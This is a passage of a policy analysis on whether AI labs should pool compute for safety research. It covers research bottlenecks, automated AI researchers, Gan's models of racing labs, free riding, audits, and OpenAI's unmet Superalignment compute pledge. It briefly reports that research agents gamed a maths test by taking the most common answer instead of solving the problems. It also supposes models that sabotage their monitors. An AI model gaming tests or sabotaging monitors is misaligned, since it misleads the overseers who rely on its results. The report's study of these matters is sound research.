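A 1 percent contribution would increase the compute Anthropic now uses for safety by about a quarter. How much that would improve safety depends partly on whether safety researchers are short of chips, and many of them say they are shorter of people than of chips.

MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that technical organisations lacked senior people who could supervise others, even when they had money to hire. MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Newcomers are more plentiful. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in 2026. A facility that doubled its chips without finding more supervisors could let existing teams run bigger experiments but could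 not easily start new teams.

Some research also costs very little to run. One researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) put computational work at "less than a thousand dollars per paper". That study was about research with human participants, and its survey respondents felt the lack of time more than the lack of funding. An older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that compute was not the main constraint for the more than 400 AI researchers of all kinds it covered. More of them named talent as important than named compute.

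Access to models is another limit. *Expert Survey* (2025) suggests that a shortage of specialists and poor access to advanced systems may both explain why there is too little research into AI reliability and security. MATS found that some safety work cannot be studied outside a frontier lab, because engineers have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions.

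The case for extra compute depends on safety methods that work better when researchers use more of it. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that safety researchers should aim for such methods, and gives the example of debate, in which two AI assistants argue with each other. A longer debate should give people more confidence in the answer. Researchers also need compute for large tests, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that capability researchers often run into this problem. Safety researchers probably do too.

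### When AI does the research

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves, which changes which resources are scarce. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

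In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for fixes to ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Experienced researchers also proposed fixes for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the researchers' fixes on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

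An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher. If each uses one chip full time at $2.50 an hour, the chip makes up less than 2 percent of the human's total cost. Nearly all of the agent's $6.50 total pays for compute, because the agent itself runs on chips. An organisation that relies on agents can therefore turn extra compute into extra research without hiring anyone.

It may then run short of people to check the results. If the five biggest labs each gave 1 percent of their chips, the resulting 61,000 could run about 23,000 agents at those prices, each with one chip for experiments. If five agents take 48 hours to produce 150 methods, 23,000 would produce about 14,000 an hour. People would have to decide which methods were worth using and whether the tests behind them were valid. Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to cheat. On a set of maths problems, for example,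 they noticed that the most common answer was often correct and relied on that instead of solving the problem they had been given.

Wen and colleagues think the main difficulty is shifting from running experiments to designing tests that agents can improve on without gaming them. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sees the main difficulty as turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing which ones matter. Africa does not expect AI to replace human judgement on these tasks within 18 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* likewise disputes the idea that safety research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable.

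When AIs run the research, compute becomes a tighter limit than researchers mainly where a computer can grade the answer. This is most true for large models, because each experiment needs many more chips and the facility would run out sooner. For questions nobody yet knows how to test, a few good senior researchers would probably help more than another thousand chips.

### Diminishing returns

Gan's economic model puts a number on what extra compute achieves. Safety research builds up knowledge, and the speed of learning depends on the share of compute that a lab gives to it:

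y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/s₀)

Here s is the safety share, s₀ is its starting value of 5 percent, and y is the speed of learning relative to the start. The first 0.5 represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab finds out by watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share speeds up learning by about 21 percent, and quadrupling it by 50 percent.

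In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the starting share of compute cuts the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning a loss of human control over AI, to 36 percent of what it would be with no safety knowledge. With twice the share, the risk would fall to 29 percent of that level, and with four times the share, to 21 percent.

The table shows how the extra compute changes the chance of a catastrophe over the 18-month takeoff period. All of it comes from compute that would otherwise serve customers, so capability research stays at 50 percent. The rows for 6, 10 and 20 percent are calculated from Gan's formulas, and the rest are Gan's own results.

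| Safety share of compute | Speed of learning | Customer service lost | Catastrophe probability, high-risk case | Catastrophe probability, low-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (start) | 1.00 | None | 75% | 25% |
| 6 percent | 1.05 | 1% | 73% | 24% |
| 10 percent | 1.21 | 6% | 65% | 20% |
| 14.8 percent | 1.36 | 11.5% | 58% | 16% |
| 20 percent | 1.50 | 18% | 51% | 14% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5 percent | Varies | 11.5% | 51% | 14% |

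Under the schedule in the last row, customers lose no more than they would under a constant 14.8 percent, but risk falls as much as under a constant 20 percent. Knowledge gained early protects against every later danger, and customers lose less when the larger share comes early. A simpler schedule does almost as well. If the lab gives safety about 26 percent of its compute for the first 12 months or so and then returns to 5 percent, the probability falls from 75 to 52 percent. A contract for a shared facility could easily specify this simpler schedule.

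### Why these are not forecasts

By this table, one extra percentage point of compute would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one or two percentage points. That would be a very large reduction in risk for 1 percent of a lab's chips, but the estimate depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

Gan assumed both the square root and the even split between learning that needs compute and learning that doesn't. If nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, doubling the safety share would speed up learning by only 4 percent. The 75 percent starting risk is a judgement from a worked example by AI Futures Project. The 25 percent figure comes from a group of forecasters estimating the chance of an AI takeover by 2100, which is a different question.

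The estimate of how much a month of safety research achieves also rests on a judgement. AI Futures Project guessed that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause in capability research and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the risk by that much.

The results are very sensitive to this productivity figure. With a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, the extra compute lowers the probability from 75 to 58 percent in the main case. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying danger is the same, the probability falls from 98 to 97 percent. At one and a half times the productivity, it falls from 51 to 31 percent.

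Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger instead continued at full strength after takeoff, falling only as safety knowledge grew, the same safety share would leave the probability at 99 percent.

The main case also assumes that learning depends on the percentage of compute used for safety, so a lab whose 5 percent grows from 5,000 chips to 40,000 learns no faster. This fits a shared facility badly, because the value of a pool lies largely in its number of chips. Gan tests a version in which the compute-based part of learning also grows with the square root of the lab's total stock. The probability then starts at 59 percent, and the 14.5 percent share lowers it to 35 percent, a fall of 24 percentage points instead of 17.

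### When the labs are racing

The figures so far describe one lab that a regulator can hold to a fixed pace. In Gan's companion model, three labs compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives first, and each lab chooses how much compute to use for capability research.

If a regulator makes all three labs use 25 percent of their compute for safety, the catastrophe probability falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would fall to about 46 percent if the labs kept capability research at 50 percent of their compute. They raise it to 75 percent because better safety makes speed less dangerous while the prize for arriving first stays the same. That leaves no compute for serving customers. A real lab would be unlikely to give up all its revenue, but the model leaves that revenue out.

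With the same 25 percent safety share and a common rule on research speed, the probability is 4.1 percent. Most of the improvement comes from going slower, since the probability is 5.8 percent under the common rule even when the safety share stays at 5 percent. But at that 5 percent share, the rule cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute and lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months. If the labs could accept at most 12 months of delay, the best common rule would leave the probability at 47 percent.

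In the racing model, each of the three labs learns only from its own safety research, except in a separate case where the labs share safety knowledge and also publish all their capability findings at once. Neither case represents a pool, whose members would share safety findings but keep most of their capability research private.

Sharing findings could increase the benefit of each lab's contribution. Suppose three labs of equal size each move 1 percent of their compute from customers to safety research, and every pooled finding helps each lab as much as its own research would. Each lab would then learn as if its safety share had risen from 5 to 8 percent. By Gan's formulas, if the labs did not race faster in response, learning would speed up by 13 percent, compared with 5 percent without sharing, and the probability would fall from 75 to 69 percent, compared with 73 percent without sharing.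 Most of this extra benefit would disappear if findings about one lab's models were useless to the others.

### When safety work makes models better

Wen and colleagues' experiment also shows how capability spillover can happen. Its aim was to learn how people might supervise AI smarter than themselves, but the agents' methods also produced a model much better at judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A lab can use such a model to train a better chatbot. The gain was large only in small models. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

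Safety research need not make models more capable. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at general tests. The methods they kept were not designed to raise the model's abilities, and largely preserved them.

Gan tests a case in which five chips of safety research advance capability as much as one chip of capability research, the same ratio that AI Futures Project assumes for its 25 percent floor. This spillover makes models arrive sooner, which leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. When safety research gets a constant 14.5 percent of compute, taken from customers, the spillover raises the probability of catastrophe from 58.1 to 58.7 percent, which cancels less than a twentieth of the benefit. Customers also get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lost. A regulator who knew this could ask customers to give up more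 compute for safety and bring the probability down to about 53 percent.

Pooling could make the spillover much larger, because every member would receive the capability gains as well as the safety findings. Suppose five equal labs each contribute 1 percent of their compute, and a fifth of the pool's work helps capability. The pool is equal to 5 percent of one lab's compute, so each lab receives capability gains worth 1 percent of its own compute, as much as it contributed. A lab that took its contribution from capability research would therefore not slow down. If it used compute that would otherwise have served customers, it would reach the end of the takeoff period about three days sooner.

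The pool would still produce safety knowledge, so it could easily be worthwhile. But for it to slow the race as well, the facility would have to keep those by-products from the labs, or capability research would need a separate limit. Measuring spillover early would also help. In Gan's tests, knowing whether spillover existed could lower risk by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with a fixed rule, far more than knowing how productive safety research was.

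### Checking what the chips are doing

None of these benefits would follow if a lab counted compute spent on other work as its contribution to safety research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists classifying and verifying what chips are being used for among the field's unsolved problems.

Verification is easiest on a joint cluster, where the facility runs the machines and can see every job. In a lab's own data centre, the lab controls the machines and the records, so it might promise 1,000 chips and provide 800. The facility could catch this by occasionally sending a job it had already timed on its own cluster. If the job could use all 1,000 chips efficiently, it would take about 25 percent longer on 800.

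Checking whether a job is really safety research is harder. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, and several would suit a shared facility. Auditors could work inside the lab, researchers could register their plans in advance, and an AI reviewer could read the code without revealing the lab's secrets to outsiders. Scher warns that some of the 28 are not ready. With AI review, for instance, inspectors would need to know that the right review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewer.

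Chen and colleagues used a small version of this system. Before an agent could train a model, it had to write a short paper describing its method. One AI monitor checked the code against the experiment's rules, and another checked that it matched the paper. The scoring system accepted only the exact code that had been approved. This worked on machines that the researchers controlled. A facility using a lab's machines would also need proof that those machines ran the approved code.

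Small projects would be the hardest to catch. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. In a pool of 61,000 H100s, an eight-chip project would use about one chip in 7,600. If auditors examined 30 projects chosen in proportion to the compute they used, as Dean and Larsen suggest for labs' own research, the auditors would have about a 0.4 percent chance of picking that project.

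A lab that secretly used eight pooled chips for capability research would take almost nothing from the pool's safety research, so auditors could ignore it if they only wanted to confirm that the lab had contributed the compute it promised. If members had also agreed not to use pooled chips to advance capability, auditors would have to look much harder, because one good idea tested on those eight chips could be worth more to the lab than all the compute it contributed.

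## Why labs might not contribute

The first obstacle to a shared facility is free riding. Suppose three labs can each give $100 million, and every dollar produces safety research worth 40 cents to each lab. A dollar then creates $1.20 of value for the three together, but the lab that gives it gets back only 40 cents.

| How many of the other two labs give | Net result of giving | Net result of withholding |
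|---|---|---|
| Neither | −$60 million | $0 |
| One | −$20 million | $40 million |
| Both | $20 million | $80 million |

A lab is $60 million better off if it keeps its money, whatever the others do. If all three labs follow this reasoning, none contributes, and each misses out on a $20 million gain.

The 40 cents is an assumption, and the labs' incentives depend on it. If each dollar returned less than about 33 cents to each lab, the three would lose money even if all of them gave. If it returned more than a dollar to each, every lab would give without persuasion.

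The return may well be low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many of AI's harms fall on outsiders, and business customers keep some of the benefit of safer models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The company may invest too little in safety because those firms do not pay it for the full benefit. Drug makers have more reason to be careful, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes to strict approval rules, liability and insurance. Similar rules for AI would raise the 40 cents.

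A lab can also free ride by joining late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experience. A lab that expects its competitors to pay for the first expensive experiments has a similar reason to wait.

### Outsiders and larger labs

A start-up might contribute nothing but still read everything the facility publishes. If it also gains 40 cents from each dollar contributed, it gains $120 million when all three labs contribute fully. This costs the labs nothing if the start-up does not compete with them. But if each lab loses 20 cents of profit for every dollar the start-up gains, each loses $24 million, which turns its $20 million gain into a $4 million loss. The labs would then have a commercial reason to reject an open facility even if they trusted one another completely.

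A larger lab may have more at stake. Suppose one of the three runs so many AI agents that each dollar of research is worth 80 cents to it. It would still be better off withholding its contribution, but only by $20 million, so a small inducement would persuade it to contribute. If the research were worth $1.10 per dollar to the lab, it would contribute even if nobody else did. It would gain $10 million, while each of the other two would gain $40 million without contributing.

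The large lab could threaten to leave unless the other labs paid their share. The others would have little reason to believe the threat, since leaving would cost the large lab $10 million.

### The prize and the shared danger

The contribution game leaves out the race between the labs. In Gan's racing model, the three labs go much faster than they would under a common rule, for two reasons.

One reason labs might not contribute is that they are competing for commercial leadership. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are tied has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with about 33 percent if all three finish together.

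Each lab also imposes a risk on the others. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three, but a lab deciding how fast to go counts only its own loss.

To compare the two causes, Gan asks how much danger an extra month of delay would have to remove before a lab accepted it:

required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly risks, so it is not quite the same as a probability. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, the harm to other labs that the lab doesn't count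 for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule, 0.25 points would be enough, because all the labs would slow down together and none would fall behind.

The next table shows what happens when Gan removes each cause from the model.

| What drives the labs | Compute used for capability research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted harm | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
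| Uncounted harm only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if Gan first makes the labs count all the harm. The average across the two orders is 65 percent. When the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, so the uncounted harm becomes the more important cause of the gap.

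These percentages don't measure real labs' motives, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use half their compute for capability research, as in the reference case. If the starting risk were below about 12 percent, impatience and uncounted harm would push the labs past half even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff period. Someone who shares the researchers' view of the danger therefore has reason to doubt that the prize is the main cause of the race.

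The contest adds a cost that the contribution game left out. By Gan's formulas, a lab that takes one percentage point of its compute away from capability research finishes about three days later, and its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 33.1 percent. If the prize were worth $100 billion, that drop would cost the lab about $190 million, slightly more than the $179 million accounting cost of a 1 percent contribution by Anthropic. If all three labs gave up the same share, their chances would stay the same.

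### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

Suppose one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, the level that the common rule would set, while its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. The careful lab has removed most of the danger from its own research but is still exposed to the danger from the other two.

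Milder restraint does not work much better. If one lab goes down to 10 percent, its rivals go to 46 percent and the probability falls to 68 percent. If all three labs went down to 10 percent, the probability would be 52 percent.

Whether rivals respond to a very small cut by slowing down or speeding up depends on the size of the prize. With three equal labs, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab has anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main case is exactly at the dividing line, so a very small cut has almost no effect on rivals. A lab that diverted 1 percent of its compute to safety should not expect its competitors to slow down in return.

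More productive safety research encourages labs to race, just as a larger safety share does. In Gan's model, making each month of safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

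Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about the effect of one company's example. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may be better off, according to an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists teach. Making that commitment believable is harder than announcing it. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

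In both models, a more crowded industry is more dangerous. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide a fixed stock of resources between safety and speed, and they shift it toward speed as the number of firms grows. Above a certain number, all the firms keep racing even though they expect the technology's arrival to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. In the main version of Gan's model, labs use 11 percent of their compute for capability research when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent when there are four, which leaves only the fixed 5 percent for safety. When Gan instead assumes that each new lab adds danger of its own, labs can do less capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases tested.

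*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a player's place in the race and the opponent's behaviour both affected the player's choices. The race was short and simplified, and the finding came from exploratory analysis rather than a test planned in advance. If real labs behave the same way, the one in last place may be the hardest to persuade to contribute.

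### When labs can answer back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, but real labs can watch their rivals and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. In their model, a safety threshold rises steadily, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is above it.

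There are three possible outcomes, depending on how dangerous it is to go above the threshold:

- If the danger is low, firms that start level at the threshold cannot keep each other at a safe pace, because each gains by racing.
- If the danger is moderate, they may both race or both keep to the pace of safety. Each holds back because it expects the other to race if it does not.
- If the danger is high, keeping pace with safety remains an equilibrium, but racing all the time does not, since even a firm whose rival always races would gain from a brief slowdown.

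In the middle case, the outcome depends on what each firm believes about its rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that is slightly ahead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races, although both firms would prefer that both hold back.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model but makes labs race harder in Gan's. Fudenberg and Koh's careful firms advance as fast as safety allows, so faster safety progress lets them grow faster and leaves them less to gain from racing. In Gan's model, better safety mainly makes a given speed less dangerous. A shared facility is more likely to reduce racing if labs can see one another's progress and tie their own pace to that of safety research. Neither model can show whether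 labs would pay for the facility, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves by itself and Gan fixes each lab's safety share.

The threat of retaliation also helps in the contribution game if the labs play it every year. A lab that withholds gains $80 million this year instead of $20 million, but if the others then stop giving for good, it loses $20 million in every later year. Giving is therefore the better choice only if the lab values a dollar next year at 75 cents or more today. If the others take an extra year to notice, the threshold rises to 87 cents. If all three labs know which round is last, the threat fails, because nobody has a reason to give in that round or, therefore, in any earlier one. Labs that expect one of them to win the race within 18 months are close to that position.

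### Cheaper compute can backfire

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that a government can make a disaster more likely by making compute cheaper, even if it does so to help labs afford both speed and safety. In their model, labs buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, and a more powerful system may be harder to make safe.

For identical labs, dearer compute improves safety only if

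θ > α / β

Here α measures how strongly safety responds to compute, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If α and β are both 0.5, cheaper compute is harmful when θ exceeds 1. For example, if θ is 2, doubling the compute used for both safety and performance multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 0.71. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by 1.19, so cheaper compute helps.

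Subsidising only one lab can also go wrong. A very large subsidy makes a disaster unlikely, because it puts the lab so far ahead that it can ignore its rivals and spend heavily on safety, but a smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. Even subsidising a lab that is somewhat more careful than its competitors can be a mistake, since they may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these results numerically at many settings but did not prove them.

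Their subsidies lower the price of all compute, so they don't directly test the effect of paying labs to do safety research. But a lab that receives money for safety work it would have done anyway can spend the savings on capability research, which has much the same effect as a general subsidy.

### Contributing in name only

A lab may want the credit for joining a pool without bearing the cost. The simplest method is to cut its own safety work:

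additionality = contribution − internal cut

Suppose a lab gives $100 million to the pool but cuts $60 million of internal research that was just as useful to all three labs, so it adds only $40 million of research. If the others give nothing, the lab loses $24 million by joining, instead of the $60 million it would lose without the cut. If all three labs do the same, they announce $300 million of contributions but add only $120 million of research, and each gains $8 million instead of $20 million.

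A lab that cut its safety research would probably keep the work that makes its own products more reliable and drop the general research that helps everyone, which is the research a pool is supposed to increase.

A cut to internal safety spending can be hard to see in a growing company. Say a lab spends $200 million on internal safety this year and would have spent $400 million next year. Instead, it contributes $100 million to the pool next year and spends $300 million internally. Its internal budget has risen by half, but its total safety spending is no higher than it would have been without the pool. An auditor could check the $300 million from the accounts but would have to estimate what the lab would otherwise have spent.

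Relabelling doesn't require the lab to cut any work. The lab registers a $50 million monitoring project that it had already planned as half of its contribution, and its researchers do the same experiments. The formula still counts the $50 million as an internal cut because the money has moved from the lab's internal spending to its contribution.

It is harder to criticize a lab for contributing chip-hours it doesn't want, since a few researchers may find them useful. At $2.50 each, 40 million chip-hours come to $100 million. But if the machines are so old, or available at such awkward times, that researchers can use only a quarter of the hours, the contribution is worth $25 million, and each lab gets $10 million of research instead of $40 million.

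A lab can also contribute good chips but withhold the models that researchers most need to study. Suppose the facility has to test old models instead, and this lowers the value of its research to each lab from 40 to 15 cents per dollar contributed. Even if all three labs contribute in full, each gets research worth only $45 million for its $100 million, so withholding models can make the pool a loss for every lab.

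Finally, a lab could steer the research towards its own products. Suppose it persuades the facility to work mainly on the kind of coding agent the lab sells. Each dollar contributed is then worth 70 cents to that lab and 20 cents to each of the others. If all three give, that lab gains $110 million and the other two lose $40 million each. Those two would soon leave or demand projects of their own.

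### Testing the remedies

The next table covers four remedies, each applied to the original game. It shows how much better off a lab is if it gives rather than withholds or, for the pledge, if it signs rather than refuses.

| Remedy | If both other labs give or sign | If neither does |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$60 million | −$60 million |
| Two-for-one match | $20 million | $20 million |
| Pledge that binds only if all three sign | $20 million | $0 |
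| Members-only results | $20 million | −$60 million |
| Audit of a binding promise, with an expected fine of $80 million | $20 million | $20 million |

With a two-for-one match, a government or foundation adds $2 for every dollar a lab gives. Each dollar given then pays for $3 of research and returns $1.20 to the lab, so the lab gains by giving, regardless of what the others do. A match of $1.50 would let the lab break even. The main drawback is the cost to the outside funder. If all three labs give $100 million each, it must find $600 million a year, twelve times the average annual value of Nvidia's pledge of compute to British safety research.

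A match also rewards contributions that don't increase a lab's total spending on safety. A lab could give $100 million, cut the same amount from its own safety research and still attract $200 million from the funder. Safety research would grow by $200 million, but the public would have paid for all of the increase. The funder could match only the additional part of each contribution, if it had a credible estimate of what the lab would otherwise have spent. Given Jensen and colleagues' results, it should also be careful about offering the match to a single favoured lab.

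Conditional pledges cost the public nothing. If all three labs must sign before any of them pays, a lab that refuses can't benefit from research the others fund. The condition is believable because the other two would each lose $20 million if they went ahead without the third. A pledge that needed only two signatures would fail because the two labs that signed would face the same loss.

With five labs and the same 40-cent return, if four went ahead, each would gain $60 million, while the fifth would gain $160 million without contributing. If the contract required all five, the fifth could refuse and expect the others to drop the condition. The four-of-five rule suggested earlier avoids this bluffing, but each lab would still prefer to be the one left out. Conditional pledges therefore work best when the pool is barely worthwhile without every member.

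The pledge must also be an enforceable contract, since each lab would gain by breaking it once the others had paid. Audits reduce the fine needed to deter this. If breaking the pledge saves a lab $60 million and auditors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $120 million. If they caught every violation, a fine just over $60 million would be enough.

How quickly labs can observe their rivals matters, as well as how accurately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm whose newest systems stay hidden can build a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer the delay, the harder it is to keep both firms at a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Shortening it makes the most difference when the danger is moderate, because firms race even with short delays when the danger is low and can hold back despite long delays when it is high.

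An audit only affects what it examines. Gan points out that the audits in the White House Accord cover safety controls but not the speed of development, so in the model each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it would without them. An auditor of a compute pool would need to see each lab's internal safety budget as well as its payments to the facility.

A levy would make every lab contribute. If the government takes $100 million from each lab and spends it on research that is just as useful, each lab gains $20 million. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a royalty that AI companies would pay from their revenue into funds for the people whose work trains the models, and compares it with a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs that goes to artists. A safety fund could collect money the same way.

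*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that requiring AI companies to insure one another through a jointly owned insurer would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. The insurer would pay for accidents, so it would have its own reason to fund research that prevents them. That incentive might protect the research from cuts better than a government budget would, though an insurer would have less interest in preventing disasters too large for it to cover.

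Neither kind of levy makes a lab share its best models or keep its own safety team. Taxes on unsafe development could also hold back innovation too much, according to earlier modelling cited by Jensen and colleagues. Subsidies for safe development did not have this drawback in that modelling, and both policies reduced risk under some conditions.

### Rewarding members or helping everyone

Sharing results only with members gives labs a reason to pay that they lack under open publication. A lab that doesn't contribute gets no results, so if the other two are contributing, it gains $20 million by joining. But a lab that contributes alone still loses $60 million, so members-only access needs a conditional pledge to get started.

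The cost falls on developers outside the pool. The start-up, which received research worth $120 million under open publication, now gets nothing.

A compromise is to give members the results first and publish them later. In the three-lab game, a lab that withholds while the others give would get $80 million of research under immediate publication, but it gains only $20 million by joining. For the compromise to work, the delay must therefore be long enough for the research to lose at least three-quarters of its value to outsiders. If a finding loses half its value every six months, that takes a year. The start-up would also have to wait a year, and would get $30 million of value instead of $120 million.

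Public money can shorten the delay. With a one-for-one match, each lab gains $140 million if all three give, while a lab that withheld as the other two gave would gain $160 million if results were published immediately. The delay then needs to reduce the value to that lab by only an eighth, which takes about five weeks if value halves every six months. A match of $1.50 or more per dollar contributed would allow the facility to publish everything immediately. A levy would too, because labs could not avoid paying by leaving the pool.

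Shared danger makes it harder to justify excluding labs that don't pay. If the facility discovers that a common training method produces models that sabotage their monitors, its members would be foolish to keep this from a rival still using the method, because in Gan's model a catastrophe at that rival would destroy them too. The rival can therefore expect members to share the finding even if it hasn't paid. Members could more easily withhold a method that makes agents less likely to delete customers' files, but customers already give labs a reason to pay for that kind of work.

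A facility could therefore publish findings about severe dangers immediately and give members a few weeks' head start on the rest. The findings published immediately would attract few contributions, so a match or a levy would have to pay for them.

Gan finds that if every lab published all its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead and the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. But a lab that kept some research private or released it late would regain a head start. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read everything the labs published. Sharing only safety findings leaves the contest for commercial leadership in place, so even a well-funded, open facility would not remove a lab's reason to race.

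## What past pledges and research consortia achieved

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI that might one day be smarter than all humans combined. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. The amount was fixed, and OpenAI had to honour the promise while competing to release better models. It disbanded the team ten months after the announcement.

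### OpenAI's missing 20 percent

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received close to that amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team's chips came out of OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more when a new project came up between budget meetings, but senior executives routinely refused.

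Nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent. One source said it could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year. Depending on the interpretation, the first-year amount could differ by up to a factor of twenty. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team, because it still had more than three years to deliver.

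The team did publish research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one. Wen and colleagues later gave their AI agents the same problem. But one source said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Five of the sources backed Leike's account. They said the chip shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and the company soon rehired him. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for the firing and took no further part in the team's work. The sources said he was the only member with enough influence to get the team chips. Another source said the shortage had existed since the team's first days.

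OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and described an approach based more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. The company moved the team's remaining staff, who had numbered about 25, to other jobs.

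The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Still, they agreed on the main point, and OpenAI offered no figures to contradict them. Their account is good evidence that the team got much less compute than it expected, but it doesn't establish how much the team used.

A shared facility could have the same problem if its chips came from each lab's quarterly budget, because product teams would ask for those chips every quarter. A contract could require equal deliveries every three months. If OpenAI had promised that in July 2023, an auditor could have spotted a missed delivery by October.

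The comparison with a pool is imperfect, because OpenAI made this promise on its own, mainly to its own staff. In a pool, the other labs would have contributed their shares, so they would have reason to complain if one lab broke its promise. They could also write a penalty into the contract, which a team inside one company could hardly do.

### Grants from competing labs

Labs have found it easier to give money. In October 2023 the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, which has raised more than $10 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the other donors as Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn.

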